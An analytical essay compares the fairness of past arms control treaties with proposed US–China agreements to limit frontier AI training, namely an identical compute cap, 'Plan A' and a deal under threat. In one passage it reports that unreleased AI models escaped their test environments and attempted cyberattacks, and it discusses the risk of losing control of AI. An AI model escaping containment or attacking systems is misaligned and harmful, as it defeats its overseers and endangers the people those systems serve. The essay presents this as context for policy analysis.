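After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, they agreed to stop for ten years and to limit their fleets. The treaty text, which Britain's foreign ministry (now the FCDO) printed in 1924, caps the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. Since no new capital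 ship could exceed 35,000 tons, the Americans and the British could each have 15 ships of the maximum size, and Japan nine.

Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, led its delegation and judged the ratio against what would happen without a treaty. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, making it less of a threat in the Pacific. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* says Japan started with 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States and 18 percent of its economic output. If those figures are right, Japan got slightly more than its existing share, and far more than it could have kept in a building race against an economy over five times as large. The treaty was a good deal for Japan by the no-agreement standard, although it failed the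 standard of item-by-item reciprocity.

In return for the lower number, Japan also got limits on American and British bases. In Article XIX, which HistoryCentral reproduces, the three powers promised to leave fortifications and naval bases as they were in certain territories. The Americans could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, and the British could not strengthen Hong Kong, but Hawaii and Singapore lay outside the freeze. Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa and several island groups. The wording was reciprocal, but Japan got most of the benefit, because a fleet loses strength as it moves away from its docks and fuel, and the Americans would have had to cross most of the Pacific to fight near Japan. Whether the whole package was balanced therefore depended on how far the limits on bases made up for Japan's smaller allowance of battleships.

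Japanese naval planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. If Japan had 70 percent of American tonnage, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just below that threshold, but at 60 percent it would be 1.67 times as strong. Japan asked for 70 percent and got 60, and many officers concluded that they could no longer defend the country. Katō Kanji, president of the Naval Staff College and the delegation's chief naval aide, represented their view. Like the minister, he started from America's enormous industrial power, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that Japan had to prepare as thoroughly as possible for a war he thought inevitable. American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent if they held out.

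In 1930 a treaty signed in London also set lower limits on heavy cruisers for Japan than for Britain and the United States. Japan's naval staff protested, and later that year a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the treaty. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. It demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States, and walked out of the talks when they refused. The limits on battleships and the freeze on bases lapsed at the end of 1936.

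Resentment of the ratio was only one of the causes. The Japanese army had occupied Manchuria in 1931, and power in Tokyo was shifting to officers who wanted no foreign limits at all. Japan's alternative to the treaty had not obviously improved since 1922. The United States could still build far more ships, and from 1940 it did. But the people in charge in Japan now judged the treaty by relative position, and by that standard it had always looked bad.

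### Unequal numbers and uncounted weapons: SALT I

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. The Americans had stopped adding missile launchers by then, while the Soviets were adding them fast. By May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements, the Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into parity, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. One of the two agreements was a treaty that set equal limits on missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze offensive missile launchers at unequal levels for five years.

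The protocol on submarine missiles, which the Federation of American Scientists has online, allowed the United States 710 launchers on 44 submarines and the Soviet Union 950 on 62. The agreement forbade new fixed launchers for land-based missiles but gave no totals. American officials counted 1,054 American launchers and about 1,618 Soviet ones.

Each country could reach its submarine launcher ceiling only by giving up older launchers. According to the official account in the Aerospace Corporation (2021) archive, the United States had to retire 54 older land-based launchers to go from 656 submarine launchers to 710. The Soviet Union also had to dismantle older launchers to go from 740 to 950. The effective totals of land-based and submarine launchers were therefore 1,710 for the United States and about 2,360 for the Soviet Union, or 38 percent more.

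Part of the case for accepting this was the overall balance of forces. The agreement did not count warheads or bombers, and the United States had about three times as many bombers. The Americans had also learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, a technology known as MIRV. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, they were five years ahead of the Soviet Union in this, and the agreement did not limit MIRV because the talks started late. The talks were due to open in autumn 1968 but began a year later, and in the meantime the United States tested the weapon successfully.

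Supporters also compared the freeze with what they expected to happen without an agreement. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American paper from the month of the signing, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year, so in five years it could have had 80 to 85 modern ones with more than 1,000 missiles. The United States had no new submarine due before the 1980s, and even a crash programme could not have delivered one before 1978 or 1979. On this forecast, the freeze limited the Soviets to 62 submarines without blocking any that the United States could have built in that period. The forecast was open to doubt, though, and the same paper concedes that the Soviets may never have intended to build more land-based missiles.

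According to an assessment in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), supporters of SALT I compared the agreed levels with what each side would presumably have had after five years without a deal, and purposely ignored the levels at the start of the talks. Opponents pointed to the higher Soviet numbers. Druckman and Wagner's *Justice and Negotiation* (2015), a review of research on fairness, describes a similar split in ordinary bargaining. People judge whether an outcome is fair by comparing themselves with others, but their satisfaction depends on what they had expected. A senator could therefore consistently believe that SALT I was both better than no deal and unfair.

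Many senators seem to have believed this, since only two opposed the SALT I agreements, according to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2009). Senator Henry Jackson knew he could not stop the agreements, so he proposed the amendment asking that future limits on American intercontinental forces not be "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". According to the blog, he wanted to give American negotiators more leverage and to make himself the judge of any agreement they reached. The freeze was easier to accept because it was temporary. *The Aftermath of SALT*, a commentary on the agreements, includes the position that the United States should not accept an inferior number in a permanent agreement.

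A negotiating paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, gives the Interim Agreement's expiry date as 3 October 1977. By then, the balance of forces behind the agreement had shifted. The Soviet Union tested multiple warheads in 1973 and was deploying them by the mid-1970s. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads each, so the lack of a limit on warheads per missile, which had favoured the United States, began to favour the Soviet Union.

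### Equal ceilings: SALT II

According to the Aerospace Corporation archive, one of the main American objectives in the second round of talks was equal numbers of missile launchers and bombers for both sides. The Soviet side proposed also counting American "forward-based systems", weapons such as aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side. In their analysis of the deal, Firmage and Henry listed the exclusion of forward-based systems among its short-term advantages for the United States. They noted that the ceiling also excluded British and French nuclear forces.

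Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. Its preamble, in the Federation of American Scientists copy, refers to "the principle of equality and equal security". The treaty limited each country to 2,400 strategic nuclear delivery vehicles at first and 2,250 by the end of 1981. In an attached memorandum, the two governments declared how many they held.

| Declared in June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
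|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Total as SALT I counted | 1,710 | 2,348 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total as SALT II counted | 2,283 | 2,504 |

When applied to the same forces, the SALT I counting rule put the Soviet Union 37 percent ahead and the SALT II rule put it 10 percent ahead.

The definitions also decided which weapons fell outside both totals. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (text from the American Presidency Project) counts a land-based launcher only if its missiles can fly more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the two mainlands. This excluded Soviet missiles that could hit West Germany but not the United States. It would also have excluded shorter-range American missiles in West Germany, even if they could hit the Soviet Union.

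To meet the limit of 2,250 launchers and bombers, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 and the United States 33, and many of the American bombers were already in storage. The treaty met the demand for equal limits, at least in the totals, but Jackson still opposed it. Within its total, the Soviet Union could keep 308 launchers for very large missiles, a type that the United States did not have and could not build under the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* traced the dispute to different assumptions about the overall balance of forces. Supporters dismissed small disparities because they thought the two sides were essentially equal, while opponents objected to them because they thought the United States was becoming inferior.

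After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to postpone its vote on SALT II, which never took place. Both governments more or less observed the treaty's limits until Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Equal limits had removed one objection to the treaty, but they were not enough to get it ratified during a crisis in US-Soviet relations. In *Politics over Promise*, an essay on domestic obstacles to arms control, Miller found that supporters of arms control were as commonly disappointed with its results as critics were.

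### Equal end points, unequal cuts: INF and CFE

SALT II did not count the SS-20, a Soviet missile that could reach all of western Europe but not the United States. The Soviet Union began deploying it in 1977. NATO responded with a plan to station new American missiles in Europe unless negotiations made them unnecessary. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed in the talks to eliminate such missiles worldwide or, as an interim step, to set equal limits at the lowest possible number, while the Soviet Union opposed any American deployment.

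In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty* calls it the first treaty to reduce nuclear arms rather than cap them.

Because the Soviet Union had more of these missiles, it had to destroy more. The State Department's International Information Programs gives totals of 1,846 Soviet missiles and 825 launchers, against 846 American missiles and 289 launchers. The difference in warheads was larger because the 654 SS-20s carried three each, for a total of 1,962, more than twice the number on all the American missiles. American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination, according to another history from the Federation of American Scientists.

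The INF Treaty satisfied item-by-item reciprocity, since both countries had the same obligation. It may also have been balanced overall, even though the Soviet Union scrapped over twice as many missiles as the United States. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could strike the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, while Soviet SS-20s could not reach the United States, so removing a few hundred American missiles was worth a lot to Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending, and would probably have accepted terms that his predecessors had refused.

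The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* reports that in July 2014 the United States first accused Russia of violating the ban with a new cruise missile. The U.S. Department of Defense dates the American suspension to February 2019 and the withdrawal to August. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was building large numbers of the missiles the United States had given up. The disputes at the end were therefore about alleged cheating and the rise of a rival outside the treaty, not about whether its terms were equal.

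The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) applied the same idea to tanks and other heavy weapons. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in 1990, after earlier talks on troop cuts in Central Europe had failed. The treaty text from the OSCE, the European security organisation, sets joint totals for the two blocs, and each could have half: 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 2,000 attack helicopters and 6,800 combat aircraft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) gives 36,000 armoured vehicles for each bloc, but that does not fit the treaty's joint total of 60,000.

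According to the fact sheet, the treaty was meant to make a surprise attack or a large offensive harder. The East had more to give up, although the two blocs disagreed on how much more. In 1988 NATO counted about 16,400 tanks of its own and 51,500 for the Warsaw Pact. A few months later the Warsaw Pact counted about 30,700 for NATO and 59,500 for itself. The Soviet army then moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered, so it had fewer to destroy.

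By the time the treaty took effect in 1992, the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, and its former members and the Soviet successor states had to divide its half of the weapons. Poland, Hungary and other former members later joined NATO. The treaty still set equal ceilings for two blocs that no longer faced each other. Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and NATO's members suspended the treaty in response.

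### Comparative research on equality and durability

Researchers have coded and compared many negotiations to test whether fair terms make agreements better or longer-lasting. The closest study for arms control is Albin and Druckman's *Bargaining over Weapons* (2014), which covers ten bilateral and ten multilateral negotiations. It separates distributive justice (how an agreement divides benefits and burdens) from procedural justice (how the parties treat each other while negotiating). In this line of research, the distributive principles are equality, proportionality, compensation and need. The Washington treaty's tonnage limits were roughly proportional to existing fleets, and its freeze on bases was a form of compensation. The procedural principles include transparency, fair representation and freedom to refuse.

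In the bilateral cases, a fairer negotiating process was strongly associated with more effective outcomes. In the multilateral cases the process made no such difference, but agreements with fairer terms were more substantial. The study therefore offers no clear support for the idea that equal terms produce better arms control between two rivals. It suggests that a fair process matters more, but this finding depends mostly on about half of the ten bilateral negotiations.

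Negotiators who treated each other fairly did not reliably reach fair terms either. Druckman and Wagner report that correlations between measures of fair treatment and fair terms ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 in the arms control sample, compared with 0.38 to 0.65 in trade negotiations. They also write that the researchers tried to avoid circular results, for example by coding justice from different material than they used for other variables. Otherwise, a coder who knew that an agreement had succeeded might be inclined to conclude that its negotiators had behaved well.

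Evidence that equality makes agreements last comes mainly from civil wars. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, Druckman and Albin coded 16 peace agreements from the early 1990s and followed each for five years. Agreements built around principles of justice suffered less from a hostile environment, and equality accounted for most of the effect. But after a civil war, former rebels and governments have to live in one state, where equality largely means equal citizenship. The United States and the Soviet Union were separate states, as the United States and China are. Druckman and Wagner found that equality mattered relatively little for reaching effective agreements in trade negotiations.

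The closest evidence on lasting agreements between states is a sample of 11 historical cases that Druckman and Wagner also summarise. The researchers measured durability by how many years an agreement stayed in force and found that principles of distributive justice were more central in the durable ones. Eleven cases are too few to show which principle to choose, though.

Five years is also a short test, and the Washington treaty would have passed it comfortably. In Walker's interview *Justice, Turning Points, and Bridging Research and Practice*, Druckman discussed the 1992 agreement that ended Mozambique's civil war. The agreement had looked like a model settlement, but after about two decades the former rebels returned to violence, disappointed by what they had gained.

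Nelson's *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (2013) examined features other than fairness in about forty arms control negotiations from 1945 to 2010. Agreements lasted longer if they had a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures. Nelson attributes the CFE treaty's long life to its intrusive confidence-building measures. SALT I was easier to reach because of its narrow scope and short duration, but it did not last. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since states that already trust each other somewhat may be the ones willing to accept intrusive terms.

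### What carries over to AI

SALT I shows that overall balance can get a deal signed when matching numbers would have prevented one. Equal launcher limits in 1972 would have required the Soviet Union to scrap hundreds of missiles or the United States to build hundreds, and probably neither would have agreed. But the Nixon administration had to defend the deal by pointing to weapons that the agreement did not mention, while critics could simply cite its unequal ceilings. An American president who accepted a looser compute limit for China because American companies had better unreleased models would have the same problem, and could not even describe those models in public.

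That uncounted advantage could also disappear sooner in AI. The American lead in multiple warheads was about five years, the same length as the agreement that relied on it. An AI lead of six to nine months would justify unequal limits for only a short time, unless the agreement also slowed the trailing party.

INF and CFE suggest that equal end points are easier to defend, because they satisfy people who want matching obligations and can also satisfy people who look at the whole package. The treaties worked because the side with more weapons, mainly the Soviet Union, was willing to come down to parity under a leader who wanted to end the confrontation. In compute, the United States is the side with more. Jackson's amendment ruled out American inferiority but not American superiority, so a senator could support it while rejecting any treaty that brought the two countries level.

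A limit that fixes China's compute at a fraction of America's would put China in roughly Japan's position in 1922. Japan accepted its ratio for over a decade, partly because the freeze on bases made the lower number tolerable and partly because the ministers in charge feared a race. Later governments resented the same terms. Real compensation, which for China could mean access to chips or models, would make such a ratio less fragile. So would an exit clause with long notice, like the naval treaty's two years, which gave Britain and the United States time to react when Japan left. An AI agreement, however, might be meant to last less than two years.

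These lessons come from a handful of famous agreements, each of which had other reasons to succeed or fail, such as a change of government or the collapse of an alliance. Inspectors or satellites can count large objects such as battleships, silos and tanks, whereas a lead in AI lies partly in software and know-how. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, though many states without nuclear weapons resent its two classes of membership. Of these five agreements, only the Washington treaty fixed an open-ended inferior ratio for a major power, so the warning about such ratios comes almost entirely from Japan's experience.

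## Adding up what each side gives and gets in proposed US–China agreements

No agreement yet limits how the United States and China train frontier AI, so an evaluator can only assess proposals. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues that sets the same ceiling on training for every country. MIRI is an American group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, to wipe out humanity if developers build it with today's methods. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, released *AI 2040*, a scenario about "Plan A", in which the two countries open their research to each other and put their data centres where the rival can destroy them. In October 2026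 the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Washington must be ready to threaten China to get a deal.

### Five steps

An evaluator can score any such design in the same way:

1. List every obligation on each party, including duties to disclose, to admit inspectors or to leave something undefended.
2. Write down what each obligation really changes, compared with what the party would otherwise have done.
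3. Set the result beside the party's no-agreement alternative, forecast for the same date.
4. Ask what a party that keeps its word loses if the other one cheats.
5. Work out where each party would stand on the day the agreement ends.

Step 2 often reveals burdens that aren't obvious from an agreement's wording. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small companies and universities in both countries. The United States has far more chips to move, but China would also have to declare its smuggled chips, which could help Washington identify and close smuggling routes.

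Step 4 covers how much harm cheating would do, regardless of how likely it is. A government can accept a poor chance of detecting cheating if the cheating would do little harm. Step 5 is included because a party that expects the deal to leave it weaker than when it joined has a reason to withdraw early.

### If nobody signs

Without a deal or a slowdown, the United States probably keeps its lead of six to nine months. Anthropic thinks the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation. The value of such a lead depends on how dangerous the race is. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the end of 2028 as his median date for AI to take over all AI research. He thinks that in a race people would more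 likely than not lose control of the result, and he fears that a sudden swing in the balance of power could start a world war. Scher and colleagues use a lower figure, the roughly 10 percent chance of extinction that many experts give, and consider even that unacceptable.

The United States could also slow down without China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, argues that Chinese companies would then slow down too, because much of their speed comes from following American companies closely. People who dismiss this option usually assume that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and overtake. ChinaTalk's calculation starts with an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.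 Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation closes half of that gap, leaving a lead of 6.5 months, which is roughly what Epoch AI observes.

ChinaTalk's analyst adds other benefits of being second, such as buying last season's training data at a tenth of the price, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of them. On this reasoning, limits on American companies' compute or on automated research would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Longer safety testing before release might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have to wait that much longer to learn from each model. The least supported number is the value of distillation, for which there is little evidence beyond a few experiments by DeepSeek. The reasoning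 also applies only to a slowdown, not a complete stop.

China's alternative to an agreement is harder to forecast. In the AI 2040 scenario, the United States has a large and compounding lead in models and compute in 2029, and China signs because it would otherwise be left powerless. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It accepts that the United States leads in models by perhaps eight months but lists areas where China leads, including electric cars, batteries, solar panels, most metals, industrial robots and electricity. China's government may therefore doubt that lagging a few months in AI would ruin it, even if it would. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) likewise describes Beijing as focused on its long-term position rather than on breakthroughs with the American president.

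### The same ceiling for everyone

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. A limit of 10²⁶ in 2025 would not have affected Alibaba, but the draft's limit is a hundred times lower and would have stopped the Chinese developers as well. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted compute, Qwen3-Max about 15 times and Grok 4 about 500 times. People could keep using existing models. Better algorithms could still raise capability under the limit, so the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions.

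Both countries accept the same obligations, but the United States gives up more because it has more compute for training. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also expect it to deprive the world of some useful AI, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets. Existing American models would still be better when the agreement was signed, but American developers could no longer use their larger compute to extend that lead. Competition would move to areas where China is strong, such as robots.

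They want Washington to accept this because they think its alternatives are worse. By their estimate, an American pause without China could last around six months before the nearest Chinese company catches up. A pause by the two countries alone would last until the next developer elsewhere caught up, probably within a couple of years. So the draft is better than Washington's alternatives only for someone who sees a serious chance that a race ends in catastrophe. China needs less persuading because it would be stopping a race in which it is behind, under a rule with the same number for both countries, and it would govern the agreement as an equal. Its main loss is the chance to overtake the US.

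A country that cheated would resume AI development from the pre-agreement frontier while the other remained paused. The United States could fall behind for the first time if China cheated, whereas China would fall further behind if the United States did. The restrictions have no end date and could last for decades, until developers know how to build superintelligence safely. If the deal collapsed early, the United States would probably restart with more chips, though American companies would have had less reason to buy them while the deal was in force.

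### Shared research and exposed data centres

Plan A slows AI development instead of stopping it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on how long a country has to react when the other cheats, summarises the timeline. The two countries agree in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan's text, explains how it would work. The governments jointly control where new chips go. They trace the existing ones and move an estimated 98.5 percent of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, at the same rate.

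Developers must also publish how they train their models, although customers' conversations stay private. Each country leaves its new data centres open to destruction. Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, describes the arrangement in its critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The United States builds almost all its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, each within the other's reach. American chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need the same from the United States. If one side breaks the deal, the other destroys the new compute, which should put both back roughly where they were before signing.

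China gains a great deal. It sees American algorithms, its companies get years to catch up, and its compute grows faster than America's. According to Forethought, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute and China 8 percent before the deal, and in 2040 they have 35 and 20 percent. The American advantage therefore shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one. Over the same period the world's compute grows about 10,000-fold, so American compute still grows more than 4,000-fold and Chinese compute about 25,000-fold.

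The United States gains time to make AI safe and sees what is happening on almost all Chinese chips. China stops at the same ceiling as the United States, and the United States can destroy China's new data centres. Alexander calls the result an "enforced tie", which he thinks China would welcome because it is currently losing. An American who accepts the tie has to believe that winning would probably turn out badly for the winner too.

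The authors do not expect all this to happen. 80,000 Hours reports that they give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites a range of 3 to 15 percent among individual authors. He also cites their estimate that the agreement would have a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Even if governments carry out the plan, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

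The deal has a nearly even chance of failing, so each side's position if it collapses matters almost as much as the terms. Both countries keep their pre-deal amount of compute in reserve, out of the other's reach. If each destroyed the other's new data centres, those reserves would restore the ten-to-one ratio, although China would keep the algorithms. Forethought doubts that either government would do this. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or spare them and race with far more compute than it had in 2029. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, the destruction would also have to include the new chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

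If neither side strikes, the race resumes with much more compute. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an AI-driven surge in progress about five times faster. The surge would therefore be 25 times faster if the agreement collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. China would also enter that race far stronger than it is today. Forethought leans towards a different design, which bans new chip factories and data centres and lets software improve slowly. That would remove the extra compute and should keep the two sides' shares closer to what they are now, which makes the design easier to defend in Washington but harder for Beijing to accept. However, better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

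### A deal made under pressure

Goldstein and Salib assume that China will never accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, and they conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. They wrote soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slower pace, and after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Eighteen months earlier, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, had proposed that the two governments back a single lab, in which neither country would come second. The newer proposal relies instead on making China worse off without a deal.

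The United States could most obviously restrict chips, rented compute and access to American models. ChinaTalk estimates that if Chinese companies could no longer follow closely, their lag would double from six or seven months to 13 or 14, which gives a rough idea of how strong the threat is. A Chinese government that refuses a treaty putting it in second place might still sign an equal one to avoid falling further behind without a deal.

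An evaluator should score such a deal twice, once against the alternative China had before the threat and once against the alternative it has after. A threat to throttle also weakens as Washington carries it out, because once a rule like November's curb on rented compute is in force, the United States can only offer to lift it. Lifting it may be hard, because the Democrats about to take over Congress can now demand a firmer line on chips, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

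Chinese pressure on the United States has recently worked better than American pressure on China. Chatham House's *The Trump–Xi summit* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Beijing threatened to withhold critical minerals and Trump had to back down on tariffs. Fakti's *The US needs China more than it wants* summarises a Foreign Affairs article by the economist Adam Posen, who argues that China can do more damage than the United States at every level of a trade conflict. China controls 80 to 90 percent of rare earth production, and Posen argues that countries lose trade wars when they depend on a supplier they cannot replace. China, however, depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, so an American threat to restrict chips is stronger than a threat of tariffs. Washington would need stockpiles or other sources of rare earths before making that threat.

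| | Identical cap | Plan A | Deal under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must | Train nothing above 10²⁴ operations, move chips to monitored sites, stop some research | Publish research, open data centres to audit, keep to a shared ceiling, leave new compute exposed | Slow frontier development; details open |
| United States gives up | Training on its larger compute and, in time, its lead | Secret methods; its compute share falls from 80 to 35 percent | Speed, and perhaps part of its lead |
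| United States gets | A stop in China too | A ceiling on China, sight of most Chinese chips, time for safety research | A slowdown in China too |
| China gives up | Its own frontier training, secrecy about smuggled chips | Secret methods, full control of its new data centres | The chance to catch up while American companies slow down |
| China gets | An end to the American lead's growth, an equal seat on the council | American algorithms; its compute share rises from 8 to 20 percent | No throttling, no permanent second place |
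| If the other side cheats | The cheat restarts alone from the old frontier | The other side must destroy most of both economies or join a faster race | The United States can throttle, China can withhold minerals |
| When it ends | Old frontier, probably with more American chips | Less than 2 to 1 in compute, or 10 to 1 if both destroy the new data centres | Depends on how many chips China has learned to make |

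### Objections in Washington

Friedman accepts that both countries have reason to fear uncontrolled AI, but argues that this shared fear does not settle who keeps the lead, who sees whose research and who sets the ceiling. Plan A attracts Beijing by giving China algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. If the terms preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see the agreement as containment. He argues that better monitoring cannot help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable, and notes that much of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet.

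He also thinks the plan needs each government to adopt the other's strengths. The United States would have to command private companies as China does, and China would have to open itself to auditors as the United States can. An American president would face Congress and the courts, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations that are easy to reverse, such as crisis hotlines, visits to declared civilian data centres, joint tests for particular dangers and some relief from export controls. An American who met Communist Party advisers in Beijing takes a similar view in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an op-ed reposted on QOSHE. In the Townhall version (2026), he calls for a "competition floor", with cooperation only on dangers that cross borders and unrestrained competition on everything else. Small deals like these have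 small entries in every row of the table, which makes them easier to sign, but they don't restrain the race itself.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, reject limits of any kind. They argue that China likes AI arms control because it would cheat while American courts made American companies obey, and because, being behind, it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. They want the United States to deny China chips, tools and talent unilaterally, and they cite estimates that US control of these supplies will last another five to ten years.

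The second reason is only partly convincing. It applies to the identical cap, which removes the main American advantage, and even more to Plan A. It is weaker against a slowdown in which both sides keep their chips because, by ChinaTalk's reasoning, Chinese companies would also slow down once they had less to follow. The objection about cheating is harder to dismiss, but the damage from cheating depends on what inspectors can see. A badly designed slowdown could still produce the outcome Dodge and Hochberg fear. Even a post in favour of the plan, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, warns that an ineffective pause can use up the lead and the political will for a better pause.

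### Objections in Beijing

According to the LessWrong critique, Plan A describes in detail how the two countries could destroy each other's data centres but includes no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 in models that keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system exists so that disputes can end differently than they would if power alone decided them. Few governments would make their economy this vulnerable to a rival without knowing how the two would handle a disagreement.

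One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. He thought open research and exposed data centres would improve on the present even without a better procedure. He conceded that the case for China wanting a deal becomes much weaker if China catches up, or does not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he argued that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the party that is falling behind always does.

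The critic answered that a vague fear of AI would not outweigh a concrete new danger. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than the American one, Beijing could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres. Beijing might also worry about an unstable American president with the same power. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows clearly whether missiles are in the air, whereas a panel of experts, who often disagree, would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. The critic's argument seems the better of the two. The author's reply shows that Plan A may improve on the status quo if governments sign it, but not that they would sign without knowing how disputes would end.

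Chinese officials also have historical reasons to distrust a stronger partner. After the First Opium War, the Treaty of Nanjing (1842) made China cede Hong Kong to Britain, pay an indemnity and open five ports. A supplementary treaty a year later gave Britain most-favoured-nation status without giving China the same right. Chinese people still call these the "unequal treaties". Britain and the United States gave up their special legal rights in China only in 1943. Any deal with a smaller number for China, or with foreign inspectors who visit only Chinese sites, invites comparison with those treaties.

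The Cold War precedent looks no more encouraging from Beijing's side. In the QOSHE op-ed, an American recalls remarking at a meeting in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken over a decade to build nuclear coordination. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." When Washington wanted China to join its nuclear talks with Russia in 2020, the Chinese arms control official Fu Cong said that China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. A column in Jewish World Review finds that Chinese researchers take AI risk seriously and publish more and more on it, but argues that it is difficult to persuade officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* judges Beijing far less likely to accept limits on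 its AI development than a rule that keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

An identical cap best answers the historical objection because its terms are equal on their face. Plan A is also symmetrical, but it would put Chinese data centres on Canadian soil under an American threat. Even if a deal had the fairest terms of the three, signing it under threat of throttling could still remind Beijing of the unequal Treaty of Nanking, signed in 1842.

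### Whether any terms beat both alternatives

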